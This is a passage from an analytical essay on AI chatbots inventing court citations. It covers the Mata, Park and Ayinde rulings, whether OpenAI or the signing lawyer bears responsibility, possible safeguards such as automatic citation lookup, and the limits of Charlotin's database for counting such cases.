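| December 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues | Yes, with law named as a field at risk | Probably, but more research needed | No figure |
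| November 2022 | Galactica's withdrawal | Yes, including references | Critics feared so | No figure; the tests covered science |
| November 2022 | OpenAI's launch post | Yes | Not discussed | No figure |
| March 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Yes, with general measurements | Yes, described in detail | No figure; calls for data on how common such failures are |

The last column still supports the case for public release. Somebody may have tested a model on legal citations before March 2023, but these warnings contain no estimate of how often it would invent a case or how often a user would file one. OpenAI's choice of testers made this easy to miss. It recruited experts in law, among other fields, but according to the card, its method of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Invented citations in a brief about a metal serving cart were not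 among those risks. According to Communications of the ACM, more than a million people tried ChatGPT within days, and the team behind it had reportedly not expected the attention.

Release has not filled the gap everywhere, because someone still has to collect and count the data that public use creates. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of non-existent references in scientific papers, describes the real-world size of the problem as still poorly understood. It appeared more than three years after ChatGPT's launch and covers a field with better indexes than most.

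### From a known flaw to fault

Weidinger and colleagues mapped risks so that laboratories could reduce them, and it would be wrong to treat their prediction of harm as a claim that OpenAI was negligent. A negligence claim would also have to show that OpenAI knew of the defect, could have foreseen the use that caused harm, and had a feasible safeguard.

OpenAI could foresee that people would use its models for legal work. By the time of the system card, its usage policies prohibited using the models to offer legal advice, so it had already considered that use. It had also told the contractors who trained GPT-4 how the model should respond to requests for such advice. Two weeks before the *Mata* filing, Allen & Overy had announced its partnership with Harvey, a separate company whose legal research platform runs on OpenAI's models. In the same report that warned of overreliance, OpenAI also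 announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a qualifying test for American lawyers. That result appeared after Schwartz had done his research, so it can't explain his trust, but it was unlikely to discourage later lawyers from relying on the model.

Much of the rest of the argument comes from Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They wrote five months before ChatGPT's launch and did not discuss invented precedents. They complained that scholars and policymakers worry about AI that works too well and neglect AI that does not work. For instance, they said debate about language models focused on sophisticated disinformation and overlooked the "mundane hazards" of releasing a faulty system too early. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 fits that complaint well, since the company prepared for political propaganda but encountered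 medical spam.

The paper examined 283 cases of AI failure between 2012 and 2021 from a public repository and sorted them by cause. One category, missing safety features, covers failures that engineers can anticipate but not fully prevent. Its example is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector from Nest Labs that owners could silence with a wave of the hand. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, and the company found in testing that people might switch the alarm off by accident. The detector was dangerous because it had no backstop, and it was recalled in 2014. By analogy, OpenAI could not stop its model from inventing cases, but it could have put a safeguard between the invented cases and the user.

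Raji and colleagues then turn to American law, which lets a person injured by a defective product sue its maker even without having bought or used it, as would be the case for someone in Avianca's position. They think such claims fit engineering failures especially well, where the maker could foresee the error and should have built a version that works. But they acknowledge that, as of 2022, no defective software had ever led to a product liability verdict. Courts had doubted that software counts as a product, and had tended to reject claims for purely financial loss, which would include lawyers' fees spent searching for fake cases.

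Another difficulty is that the argument is about products that fail at their basic function. ChatGPT did much of what people wanted from it, so it isn't much like a fraud detector that accuses innocent people. The criticism has to be the narrower one that ChatGPT supplied citations even though it was unfit to do so.

In *Large Libel Models* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh observes that language models routinely make up damaging allegations about people, complete with invented quotations and newspaper articles. He argues that a company might be liable if it has been notified of a particular falsehood and refuses to act. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary, he also argues that it might be liable for negligence if a flaw in the product's design causes it to produce defamation, especially if a private person can show a loss, such as a job. In *More Negligence Theories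 in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in Reason, he compares this with a lawsuit over a defective product design and suggests that a company might be negligent if its program doesn't check that the quotations it gives exist in its training data.

Volokh's theory concerns reputation, so it covers only part of what happened in *Mata*. It comes closest to helping the real airline that the invented "Varghese" case accused of turning away a passenger. It does not obviously help Avianca, which lost time and money. Other scholars leave the same gap, because an invented precedent usually injures nobody's body or reputation. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes Jane Bambauer's work on duties of care when an AI's false statements lead to physical harm, and a companion article that treats AI defamation as a product liability problem. *First Amendment Limits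 on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) also argues that American free speech law probably protects AI output, with exceptions such as defamation.

The charge that OpenAI was at fault in *Mata* is thus put together from other people's arguments. Its legal basis is weak, but it is considerably stronger as a moral argument if an affordable safeguard existed.

### What the safeguards would have cost

OpenAI had several options in late 2022, and each would have taken something away from users.

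OpenAI could have trained the model to be more cautious. It had considered this, and objected in the launch post that a more cautious model declines questions it can answer correctly. That is a real drawback, and it would have affected every subject, not just law.

Refusing only to provide case citations would have deprived users of much less. The model could still have explained what the Montreal Convention says without naming precedents. OpenAI was already training its models to refuse dangerous requests. People without lawyers would have lost some leads to real cases. Filters can be clumsy, as Galactica showed when it returned nothing for "racism" or "AIDS", but legal citations have such a rigid format that a program can easily recognise them.

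Retrieval, in which the model answers from documents it finds in a database, addresses the underlying cause of invented citations. In the 2022 Galactica paper, Meta's researchers compared the model with search tools that could pick only from an index of real references. The best of these tools found the reference missing from a passage 8% of the time, against 37% for Galactica. For references to machine-learning methods and datasets, the故figures were 31% and 52%. An answer built on search alone would have been safer, because the tools could not invent a paper, but on this evidence it would also have been a good deal less useful.

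OpenAI could have avoided most of that loss by letting the model propose a case and having an ordinary program look it up before the user saw it. The program would have kept correct citations and removed invented ones. All eight fakes in the table of *Mata* citations would have failed the check, because each citation leads to a different case. Volokh proposed a similar check for quotations. Looking up cases would have added a delay, required access to a good archive of decisions for each country, and raised false alarms over real but obscure rulings. It also would have missed real authorities whose content was misrepresented, such as *Rimstat*.

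No one seems to have published a trial of such a check on legal citations at the time, but the technique was feasible. Before GPT-4's launch, one of OpenAI's testers connected the model to a literature search, a web search and a chemical database to see whether it could find and buy chemicals. The tester's instructions included the line "Do not guess compound SMILES, use tools to get them." SMILES are text codes for molecules, and a model should look them up, just as it should look up the page number of a court case. More recent proposals for scientific publishing, such as *Agentic publications* (2025), make automatic reference checks a standard safeguard.

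The least disruptive option was a specific notice beside every citation, warning that the case might not exist and that the user should look it up. This would have barely reduced the model's usefulness. It is unclear how much the notice would have helped, and OpenAI's own early studies suggested that a model's cautious language can make people trust it more.

Whether a safeguard is affordable also depends on the harm it prevents, and the numbers needed to estimate that harm are missing. The expected loss to other people from one request for precedents is *q* × *p* × *L*, where *q* is the share of answers that contain an invented case, *p* is the share of users given such an answer who file it unchecked, and *L* is the cost of one such filing to the other side and the court. With the hypothetical figures used earlier, 30% for *q* and 1% for *p*, and an assumed *L* of $5,000, the expected loss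 is $15 per request. It falls to $1.50 if only 1 in 1,000 of those users files unchecked, and to 15 cents if 1 in 10,000 does.

An automatic lookup, once built, would probably cost less than any of these amounts. OpenAI didn't know the true rate, which is the best reason for learning by release, but this hardly affects the case for such a cheap check. It matters much more for expensive measures such as refusing all legal questions, which might be justified if the amount were $15 but absurd if it were 15 cents.

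### OpenAI's reply that it had warned users

The developer could naturally answer that users knew the risk, or should have. The warning was public, prominent and accurate. Raji and colleagues count instructions and warnings among the ways a designer can prevent misuse, so by their account OpenAI had taken some steps to prevent it.

But the warning was general. A lawyer told that answers may be "incorrect" might expect a bad summary of a real case or an out-of-date rule, since those are the errors that people and databases make. Schwartz testified that he had not imagined a case could be made up entirely. OpenAI could have written "may invent court decisions that do not exist", which is just as short, and after Galactica it had good reason to write something like it. In the system card, the company itself treated documentation and cautious wording as only part of the answer, and said that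 reducing overreliance takes multiple defences.

In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argues that a company does not escape liability for libel by noting that its output may be erroneous. He takes more seriously the argument that AI output is a valuable first stab at research, which users can then check for themselves. Reason's *The First Stab Theory* presents this as perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. He also acknowledges, in Reason's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that allowing any libel claims over AI output will bring many more of them, sound or not. If the cost of those claims kept useful chatbots off the market, people who cannot afford a lawyer would be among those who lose out.

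The first-stab argument works well for a user who checks the output, but less well for the other side in a lawsuit, who gets the unchecked version and has no say in the matter. A warning on ChatGPT's web page could inform Schwartz's choice to rely on it, but Avianca's lawyers made no such choice and still had to search for seven missing cases. OpenAI paid nothing toward the search or the sanction. Its remaining defence is that it could reasonably expect a lawyer, who has a professional duty to read the cases, to do so before citing them in court.

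## The view that responsibility lies with whoever signs the filing

Most courts and professional bodies hold lawyers responsible for the accuracy of the filings they sign. In the *Mata* ruling, Judge Castel wrote that good lawyers properly take help from junior colleagues, law students, encyclopedias and databases, and he treated reliable AI tools the same way. But he added that, under existing rules, lawyers have "a gatekeeping role" and must make sure that what they file is accurate. A lawyer can therefore get a draft from anywhere, but is answerable for all of it once they sign. One judge at the Southern District of New York, the court that heard *Mata*, allows ChatGPT on the same terms in 2025 practice rules, which warn that "unqualified reliance" on it may break Rule 11.

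### *Park*, Opinion 512 and *Ayinde*

Seven months after *Mata*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, took the same position in *Park v. Kim* (2024). Jae Lee, a lawyer, was appealing the dismissal of her client's lawsuit. Her reply brief cited only two court decisions, and the judges could not find one of them. When they ordered her to supply a copy, Lee explained that she had searched for a long time for a case to support a point about injured workers' pay, which she thought uncontroversial, and had asked ChatGPT when she found none. She wrote that it had been reliable before, for instance when she was trying to find an antique furniture key. She had filed the final version of the brief eleven weeks after the *Mata* ruling.

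The judges held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, "at the very least", to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. They could "think of no other way" to make sure an argument rests on existing law. Lee had suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges answered that a licensed lawyer does not need a special rule to know that her filings must be accurate. They referred her to the court's disciplinary panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary. The appeal failed for an unrelated reason, the client's repeated refusal to obey orders to hand over evidence.

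The American Bar Association, the largest national body of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advice on the association's model ethics rules, which states adapt for themselves, so it does not bind anyone directly. Under it, lawyers should understand what a generative AI tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts, and should check its output as closely as the tool and the task demand. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. The standard is stricter for court papers, where a lawyer must review everything the tool produced, including citations, and correct the errors before filing.

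In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five fictitious cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI. In the other, a man suing a bank used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court. According to Linklaters' *AI check your cites Ayinde judgement*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

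The judges treated the lawyers as responsible in both cases. As Edge (2025) summarises the ruling, lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and lawyers who rely on other people's research have the same duty. So the solicitor could not leave the checking to his client.

Forey argued in her defence that her legal principles were sound and that real cases would have supported them. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point". Tumbridge quotes the passage at length in *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?* The court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, partly because she was junior and had already been publicly criticised and reported to her regulator.

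### A duty older than chatbots

Neither court relied on a new law about AI. The Second Circuit took its standard from a 1990 Supreme Court decision, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is "legally tenable". It also quoted its own 2013 statement that judges may sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for misrepresenting facts or making frivolous legal arguments. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) calls the duty to validate every citation an "old-fashioned notion".

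Invented citations also predate chatbots. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton paper, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) cite a December 2009 order in which a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation. They add that such fabrications used to be rare. One order is thin evidence of how courts usually punished them, but the duty and the power to punish are both old, which is all the argument requires.

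On this view, a lawyer's duty to check a filing is older than AI, so the technology's novelty is hardly an excuse. Judges still disagree about how much that novelty should reduce the penalty. In a 2026 case described by the New York State Bar Association, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia only reprimanded a lawyer because it had never warned lawyers about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary.

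English tribunals have been less forgiving, although they too distinguish ignorance from deceit. Judge Lindsley (2025), in *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh*, considered the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, who had cited a non-existent immigration case called "Y (China)". Judges at an earlier hearing doubted the citation and gave him a copy of *Ayinde* and the lunch break to consider his position. He asked ChatGPT again over lunch, then told them the citation was correct. Lindsley accepted that Rahman had probably not understood ChatGPT's limitations until he read *Ayinde* and took some training, so the tribunal ruled out contempt proceedings and a police investigation, but it still referred him to his regulator.

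The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) later ordered a lawyer's removal from the register of Registered Foreign Lawyers for misconduct that included citing non-existent cases, although nobody had alleged dishonesty. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it was in March 2023. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, says in *AI in law* that anyone can discover the risks with an ordinary internet search.

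### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The duty also has an economic justification, though the judges do not put it in these terms. Guido Calabresi, writing about accidents in 1970, and legal scholars since then have argued that responsibility should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. With an invented citation, that person seems to be the signer.

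If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to look up and skim, checking them all takes 100 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and five minutes is too short for a long opinion, but Tumbridge quotes a Canadian judge who remarked that one misused case ran to 29 paragraphs and "would take only a few minutes to review". At five minutes per case, Lee could have checked both of hers in ten minutes.

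Anyone who checks the citation later needs more time. A lawyer who fails to find an opponent's case in one database must try others before telling a judge that it does not exist. Letters and orders follow, and perhaps a hearing. If all this takes the other side and the court 500 minutes, again an invented figure, they lose five times as much time as the signer saved.

This comparison overstates the benefit of checking, because signers have to check every brief and only some contain fakes. If one in ten unchecked briefs did, ten signers would spend 1,000 minutes to save other people 500. The argument still holds because lawyers have to read their cases anyway, to find out whether they help the client. Someone who has read a case already knows that it exists, so checking for fakes adds almost no time.

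The chatbot's maker is a stronger candidate for the party that can prevent these errors most cheaply. The automatic lookup that OpenAI could have added would catch a non-existent case for much less than five minutes of a lawyer's time costs. But only a reader who knows what the brief claims can catch a misrepresented authority, and the maker usually never sees the finished brief. The economic argument for putting the duty on the signer is therefore strong for misrepresented authorities and weaker for fabricated citations, the kind that made *Mata* famous. Its defenders can add that a signer's check works whichever tool produced the draft, even if the tool's maker took no precautions.

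The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in the UK, requires a lawyer who signs an application for judicial review to confirm in the paperwork that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point (*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). The judges wrote that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake case through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses one in their own work. LoDuca would have fared badly under that standard, because he signed Schwartz's brief after reading it for flow and grammar.

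### Signers who have no lawyer

The reasoning in *Park* relies on professional training. The Second Circuit said that the duty of "a licensed attorney, who is a member of the bar" needed no special rule. A self-represented litigant has no such training. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which judges acknowledge that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate cases. An estimate of five minutes per case is far too optimistic for someone who has never read a court opinion.

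Defenders reply that people can check whether a case exists without a law degree or a subscription. In *Ayinde* the judges called any lack of textbooks and databases "marginal mitigation" at most, because Forey could have searched the National Archives' website, which is also open to the public. Rule 11 also covers people who sign for themselves, but it requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", so a judge can expect less of them than of a lawyer.

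Courts have generally applied this duty to people without lawyers too, but less strictly. The New York State Bar Association reports a 2026 child custody appeal in which the judges held that filing a brief with false, unverified AI output deserves a sanction even when the filer has no lawyer. Chambers and Partners' *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes an English ruling that litigants without lawyers, "however inexperienced", must not mislead by supplying fabricated authorities, though they get much more latitude than professionals in how they conduct a case.

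This is a fair answer to fabricated citations if the litigant knows to check them. It helps much less with misrepresented authorities, because a layperson may read an entire opinion and still not be able to tell whether it supports the argument. A federal court in Missouri avoided this difficulty with a notice telling self-represented litigants that they may not use generative AI to draft any part of their filings. The Second Circuit quotes the notice in a footnote. Full compliance would prevent the errors, but litigants would also lose AI's help with drafting.

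### The bill for opponents and courts

A duty to check protects the other side only if the signer performs it. When Lee and Rahman did not check their citations, judges had to search for the cases. The Upper Tribunal calls a judge's search for a non-existent case "a fool's errand" that takes time from other people's cases. In Rahman's case, Lindsley also found that "Y (China)" had contributed to an earlier judge's decision to let the appeal proceed, and so may have wrongly prolonged the litigation.

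The usual reply is that a court can make the signer pay the costs. In an Oregon lawsuit over a family winery, the judge ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay $95,000 toward the defendants' legal fees, according to the New York State Bar Association. The lead offender had to pay 85% of that, plus a separate sanction of $15,500. Such an order can roughly compensate an opponent, but only after somebody has spotted the fake citation. It is worth little if the signer has no money, and it does not make up for the judge's lost time.

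The duty also does not rest entirely with the signer. In a Mississippi age discrimination case, the judge disqualified three lawyers over a filing with invented cases, then criticised their opponents for not reporting the problem. The judge could reasonably want every available safeguard, but this gives lawyers who did nothing wrong a duty to look for other people's mistakes.

### What the signature settles about the maker

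Rahman told the tribunal that ChatGPT had misled him and that he was therefore "also a victim". Lindsley did not accept this as an excuse. But the tribunal was deciding only whether to report a barrister to his regulator, and OpenAI was not a party to that case or to *Mata*, *Park* or *Ayinde*. These rulings establish what a signer owes the court, but not whether a company that foresaw the misuse owes anything to the people it harmed.

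To clear OpenAI, a defender of this view must also argue, for example, that the company was entitled to rely on lawyers to read the cases they cite. American negligence law sometimes excuses an earlier party when someone else's later misconduct causes the harm, but much less readily when that misconduct is what made the earlier conduct risky. OpenAI discussed overreliance in its own safety analysis of GPT-4, so it would have trouble presenting an unchecked filing as a surprise, at least from March 2023 onward.

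A more modest defence of the signer's duty is stronger. Two parties can be at fault for the same fake case, and a lawyer still has a duty to the court even if a software company also behaved badly. Courts can act against the signer at once, while a claim against the maker would face legal obstacles to suing over software and purely financial loss. And if lawyers could shift all the liability to OpenAI, they would have less reason to read the cases they cite.

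## How many cases there are and what they cost

All three views depend on how much harm invented citations do, but for almost two years after the *Mata* ruling hardly anyone counted the cases. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris, started counting them in April 2025. While discussing the limits of language models with a class, he realised there was little data on hallucination in court. He told Robert he wanted to check whether it was "actually an issue" and, if so, to what extent.

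One academic started a list of these cases alongside his teaching, although collecting them was nobody's job. Journalists, researchers and even some judges now cite it.

### What the database counts

Charlotin lists a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had made up, and if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An accusation by the other side is usually not enough, but he includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". Most entries involve fake citations, but other AI inventions qualify too. He says the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court papers.

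Entries vary in size. *Mata* is one entry, although Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions in it. Another entry is a Georgia bankruptcy case in which a debtor cited a single decision that the court could not find.

He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Jukka Ruohonen, who analysed 719 entries for Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), points out that the details of this process are not openly documented. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the search to see what it misses.

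The list grew quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases from 12 countries, more than 30 of which Charlotin had added in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), he was adding two or three a day in September and five or six by December. In OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), he describes a day with ten cases from ten courts. The October figures below come from Vaquill AI, a vendor that follows the database.

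| Date | Decisions listed | From US courts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | not reported |
| December 2025 | 712 | not reported |
| April 2026 | over 1,200 | about 800 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | not reported |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | not reported |

Charlotin's list grew eighteenfold in eighteen months. Some of the early growth came from adding rulings from the two years before the list began. But about 90% of the 712 decisions listed in December 2025 were from that year, so most of the growth came from new rulings.

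People who look at these numbers disagree about how alarming they are. In December 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing in size". Eleven months later Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His view deserves some weight because he has built an automated citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he would gain more from calling the problem large. But he is making a judgement about the proportion of cases, which his database can't establish because it only counts them.

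### Whether the numbers are falling

Robert also reports that the count has fallen in every quarter of 2026. The daily averages in the table are simple divisions.

| Quarter of 2026 | Decisions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but that explanation needs evidence about the tools themselves. It also assumes that the fall is real, which it might not be for several reasons.

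The last row is the least reliable. It covers 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would total about 200 decisions, little more than half the third quarter's total, but Charlotin has also had the least time to find these decisions.

The list can gain many decisions after the year in which they were issued. The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions dated before 2026. In December 2025 the list held only 712. Some of the other 232 were probably issued in the last two weeks of the year, since Ruohonen's data, which ended in mid-December, already had 719. The rest must be rulings that Charlotin found after the year had ended, and they raised the count for the years before 2026 by between a fifth and a third.

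A similar correction could erase much of the decline. The third quarter would need 86 more decisions, an increase of 23%, to match the first. But late additions seem to be slowing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) took figures from the database in October 2026, when it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. That left 939 from earlier years, only five fewer than the database listed in late November. The first three quarters of 2026 seem to have gained at most a few dozen decisions over the same weeks. They may gain more, but 86 in the third quarter alone looks unlikely.

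In *Mata*, the ruling came sixteen weeks after the filing. A steady delay only shifts the dates, so a peak in rulings in early 2026 would reflect a peak in filings in late 2025. The delay would create a false decline only if courts were taking longer to rule than before.

Judges may also have stopped writing about the problem. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, complained in July 2025 that her court had few resources for finding fake citations, "let alone surveying the burgeoning caselaw on this subject". A judge with this view can strike out a fake citation in one sentence. Charlotin's list excludes passing references, so the list would omit that ruling. If enough judges did this, the count would fall even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

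The count also depends on how much time Charlotin can spend looking for cases. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

The fall from the first quarter of 2026 to the third is probably real but modest, and the fourth quarter's figure is too recent to tell us much. The third-quarter figure was still high, at about 70% above the quarterly average for 2025. About 870 of the listed decisions seem to date from that year, or roughly 220 a quarter.

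### What the total misses and what it wrongly includes

The database's main limitation, according to UNC Law Library, is that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and then only if the court reported it. It misses fake citations that the other side never looks up and those that a lawyer quietly withdraws. It also misses incidents like one Willison heard about in 2023, in which a small claims judge was not bothered by the invented cases in a ChatGPT brief.

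Some fake citations also get past judges. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court unwittingly adopted bogus citations from an order a lawyer had drafted for it. An expert told Ars Technica that more such cases are likely because busy judges rely on lawyers to draft proposed orders (*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). According to Demir, the documented cases now include judges' own orders.

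Westlaw and Lexis editors put a warning on any decision that discusses suspected AI fabrications, so their counts provide a partial check on Charlotin's searches. UNC Law Library compared the three counts in early June 2026.

| Source | Federal decisions | State decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database, US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

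The three counts agree fairly well for federal courts, so Charlotin is unlikely to have missed many published federal rulings. They differ much more for state courts, where he lists over twice as many decisions as Westlaw. The comparison would be more useful if someone matched the lists case by case. A standard method could then estimate the true total by multiplying two lists' counts and dividing by their overlap. For example, if 800 of Lexis's 889 decisions were also among Charlotin's 1,058, the estimate would be about 1,180 US rulings, with about 30 on neither list. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and it leaves out fakes that no court mentioned.

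In October 2026 about 68% of the entries were American, and the rest came from dozens of other countries. Charlotin says his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the high American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

Other errors make the total too high. In many entries, nobody admitted using AI and the court only suspected it. Charlotin marks the tool in these as "Implied". In the Georgia bankruptcy case, the court wrote only that the citation appeared incorrect and might be an AI hallucination. An entry from the same day, *Sauls v. Pierce County*, rests on a single misrepresented case and an implied use of AI.

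Misrepresented authorities appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted. They are the weakest evidence of AI use, because lawyers were overstating what courts had decided long before chatbots existed. Human typing errors can also look like fabrications. When Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, the systems found more than ten real mistakes by the original authors. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter when the case was in volume 276. A judge who saw that error today might well suspect that ChatGPT had made up the citation.

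Missed cases are probably a bigger problem for the count than doubtful entries. Removing every doubtful entry could take away only some of the 2,334 cases, but the number of fakes that went unnoticed has no such limit.

### Turning a count into a rate

Ruohonen calls the listed cases "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation and suggests that the number would probably still be relatively small if undetected cases were added. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite federal statistics showing 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025. Charlotin's list included roughly 720 federal decisions in June 2026, which is one for every 880 pending cases, or 0.11%.

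This partly supports Charlotin's view, since the great majority of federal lawsuits have no known connection with invented citations. But the figure doesn't measure how likely a brief is to contain a fake. The 720 decisions accumulated over three years and may include criminal cases and appeals, while the 633,000 are civil cases open at one time. A lawsuit can involve dozens of filings, or end before anyone cites a precedent. The 720 decisions also cover only fakes that a judge wrote about.

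The rate also depends on the denominator. Someone worried about AI would want to know how often people who draft with AI file a fake citation, which requires knowing how many people draft with AI. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California studied 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits and found AI-generated text in one in five recent complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The next table shows how much the rate changes if that share applied to all pending cases, and if only one fake in ten (an invented figure) led to a listed decision.

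| Assumption | Cases per fake |
|---|---|
| All pending federal civil cases, only known fakes | 880 |
| Only cases drafted with AI (one in five) | 176 |
| All cases, but courts record only one fake in ten | 88 |
| Both changes | 18 |

The available data do not rule out a rate of 1 in 880, which could be dismissed as a nuisance, or a rate of 1 in 18, which would be a serious failure.

Even the share of filings drafted with AI is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes a study of complaints in four state courts. Signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to over a third of the examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. But one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate the detectors, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as examples that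 an AI had almost certainly helped to write. They regard their estimates as conservative. Complaints are also an imperfect guide to how often AI is used in briefs, which argue from precedent, because complaints mainly set out facts and claims.

### How science got a true rate

Researchers studying scientific papers have come much closer to a true rate, because they can check every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers, drawn from three archives of preprints (papers posted before journal review) and a sample of published biomedical articles.

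The researchers first searched for each title in two large indexes of scientific literature and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic references and to clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Some titles still had no match, but obscure sources and formatting errors had always produced a few of these. The unmatched share had been stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucination.

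By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in the published biomedical articles, 0.39% in arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science) and 1.91% in SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

Charlotin's count lacks the audit's baseline. A court that finds a wrong citation has to guess whether AI was responsible, whereas the audit doesn't require judging whether AI produced any particular reference. The audit also measures how many non-existent references get past human checks. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. In a set of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

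The paper predicts that the problem will be worse in legal filings, because science has better indexes and editors who review papers. This is plausible when only one side turns up or neither has a lawyer. But when both sides have lawyers, each has a strong motive to check the other's citations, and few journal reviewers have a comparable motive.

Checking every reference can still produce a wrong count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. Reading the references from the papers' source files instead lowered the rate to about 0.14%. Errors in extracting and classifying the citations had made the first figure more than a hundred times too high.

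Two large audits also differ on how common fabricated references are. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the share rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, an increase roughly ten times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a standard identifying number, which invented papers often lack. They also allow that some fakes came from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell bogus research. Both studies found that the rate was still rising when their data ended.

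Auditing court briefs in the same way would be harder because the official federal records system charges by the page and CourtListener, the free archive, is incomplete. In Liu and colleagues' test, CourtListener lookups found no match for 132 correct citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. An audit that relied on either model could easily repeat the 17% mistake.

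### What it costs to expose a fake

Counting cases also gives a mistyped page number the same weight as a ruined lawsuit. Courts have set a monetary value on some of the harm by ordering the people responsible to repay the lawyers who exposed the false citations.

In Chicago, two families won judgments of more than $32 million after claiming that lead paint in public housing had made their children ill. The housing authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, filed a motion with a fake citation. In December 2025 a judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the motion, Larry Mason, to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Cities 92.9, a local broadcaster, reported that all $59,500 was to go to the families' law firm.

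In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge noted that the lawyer had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

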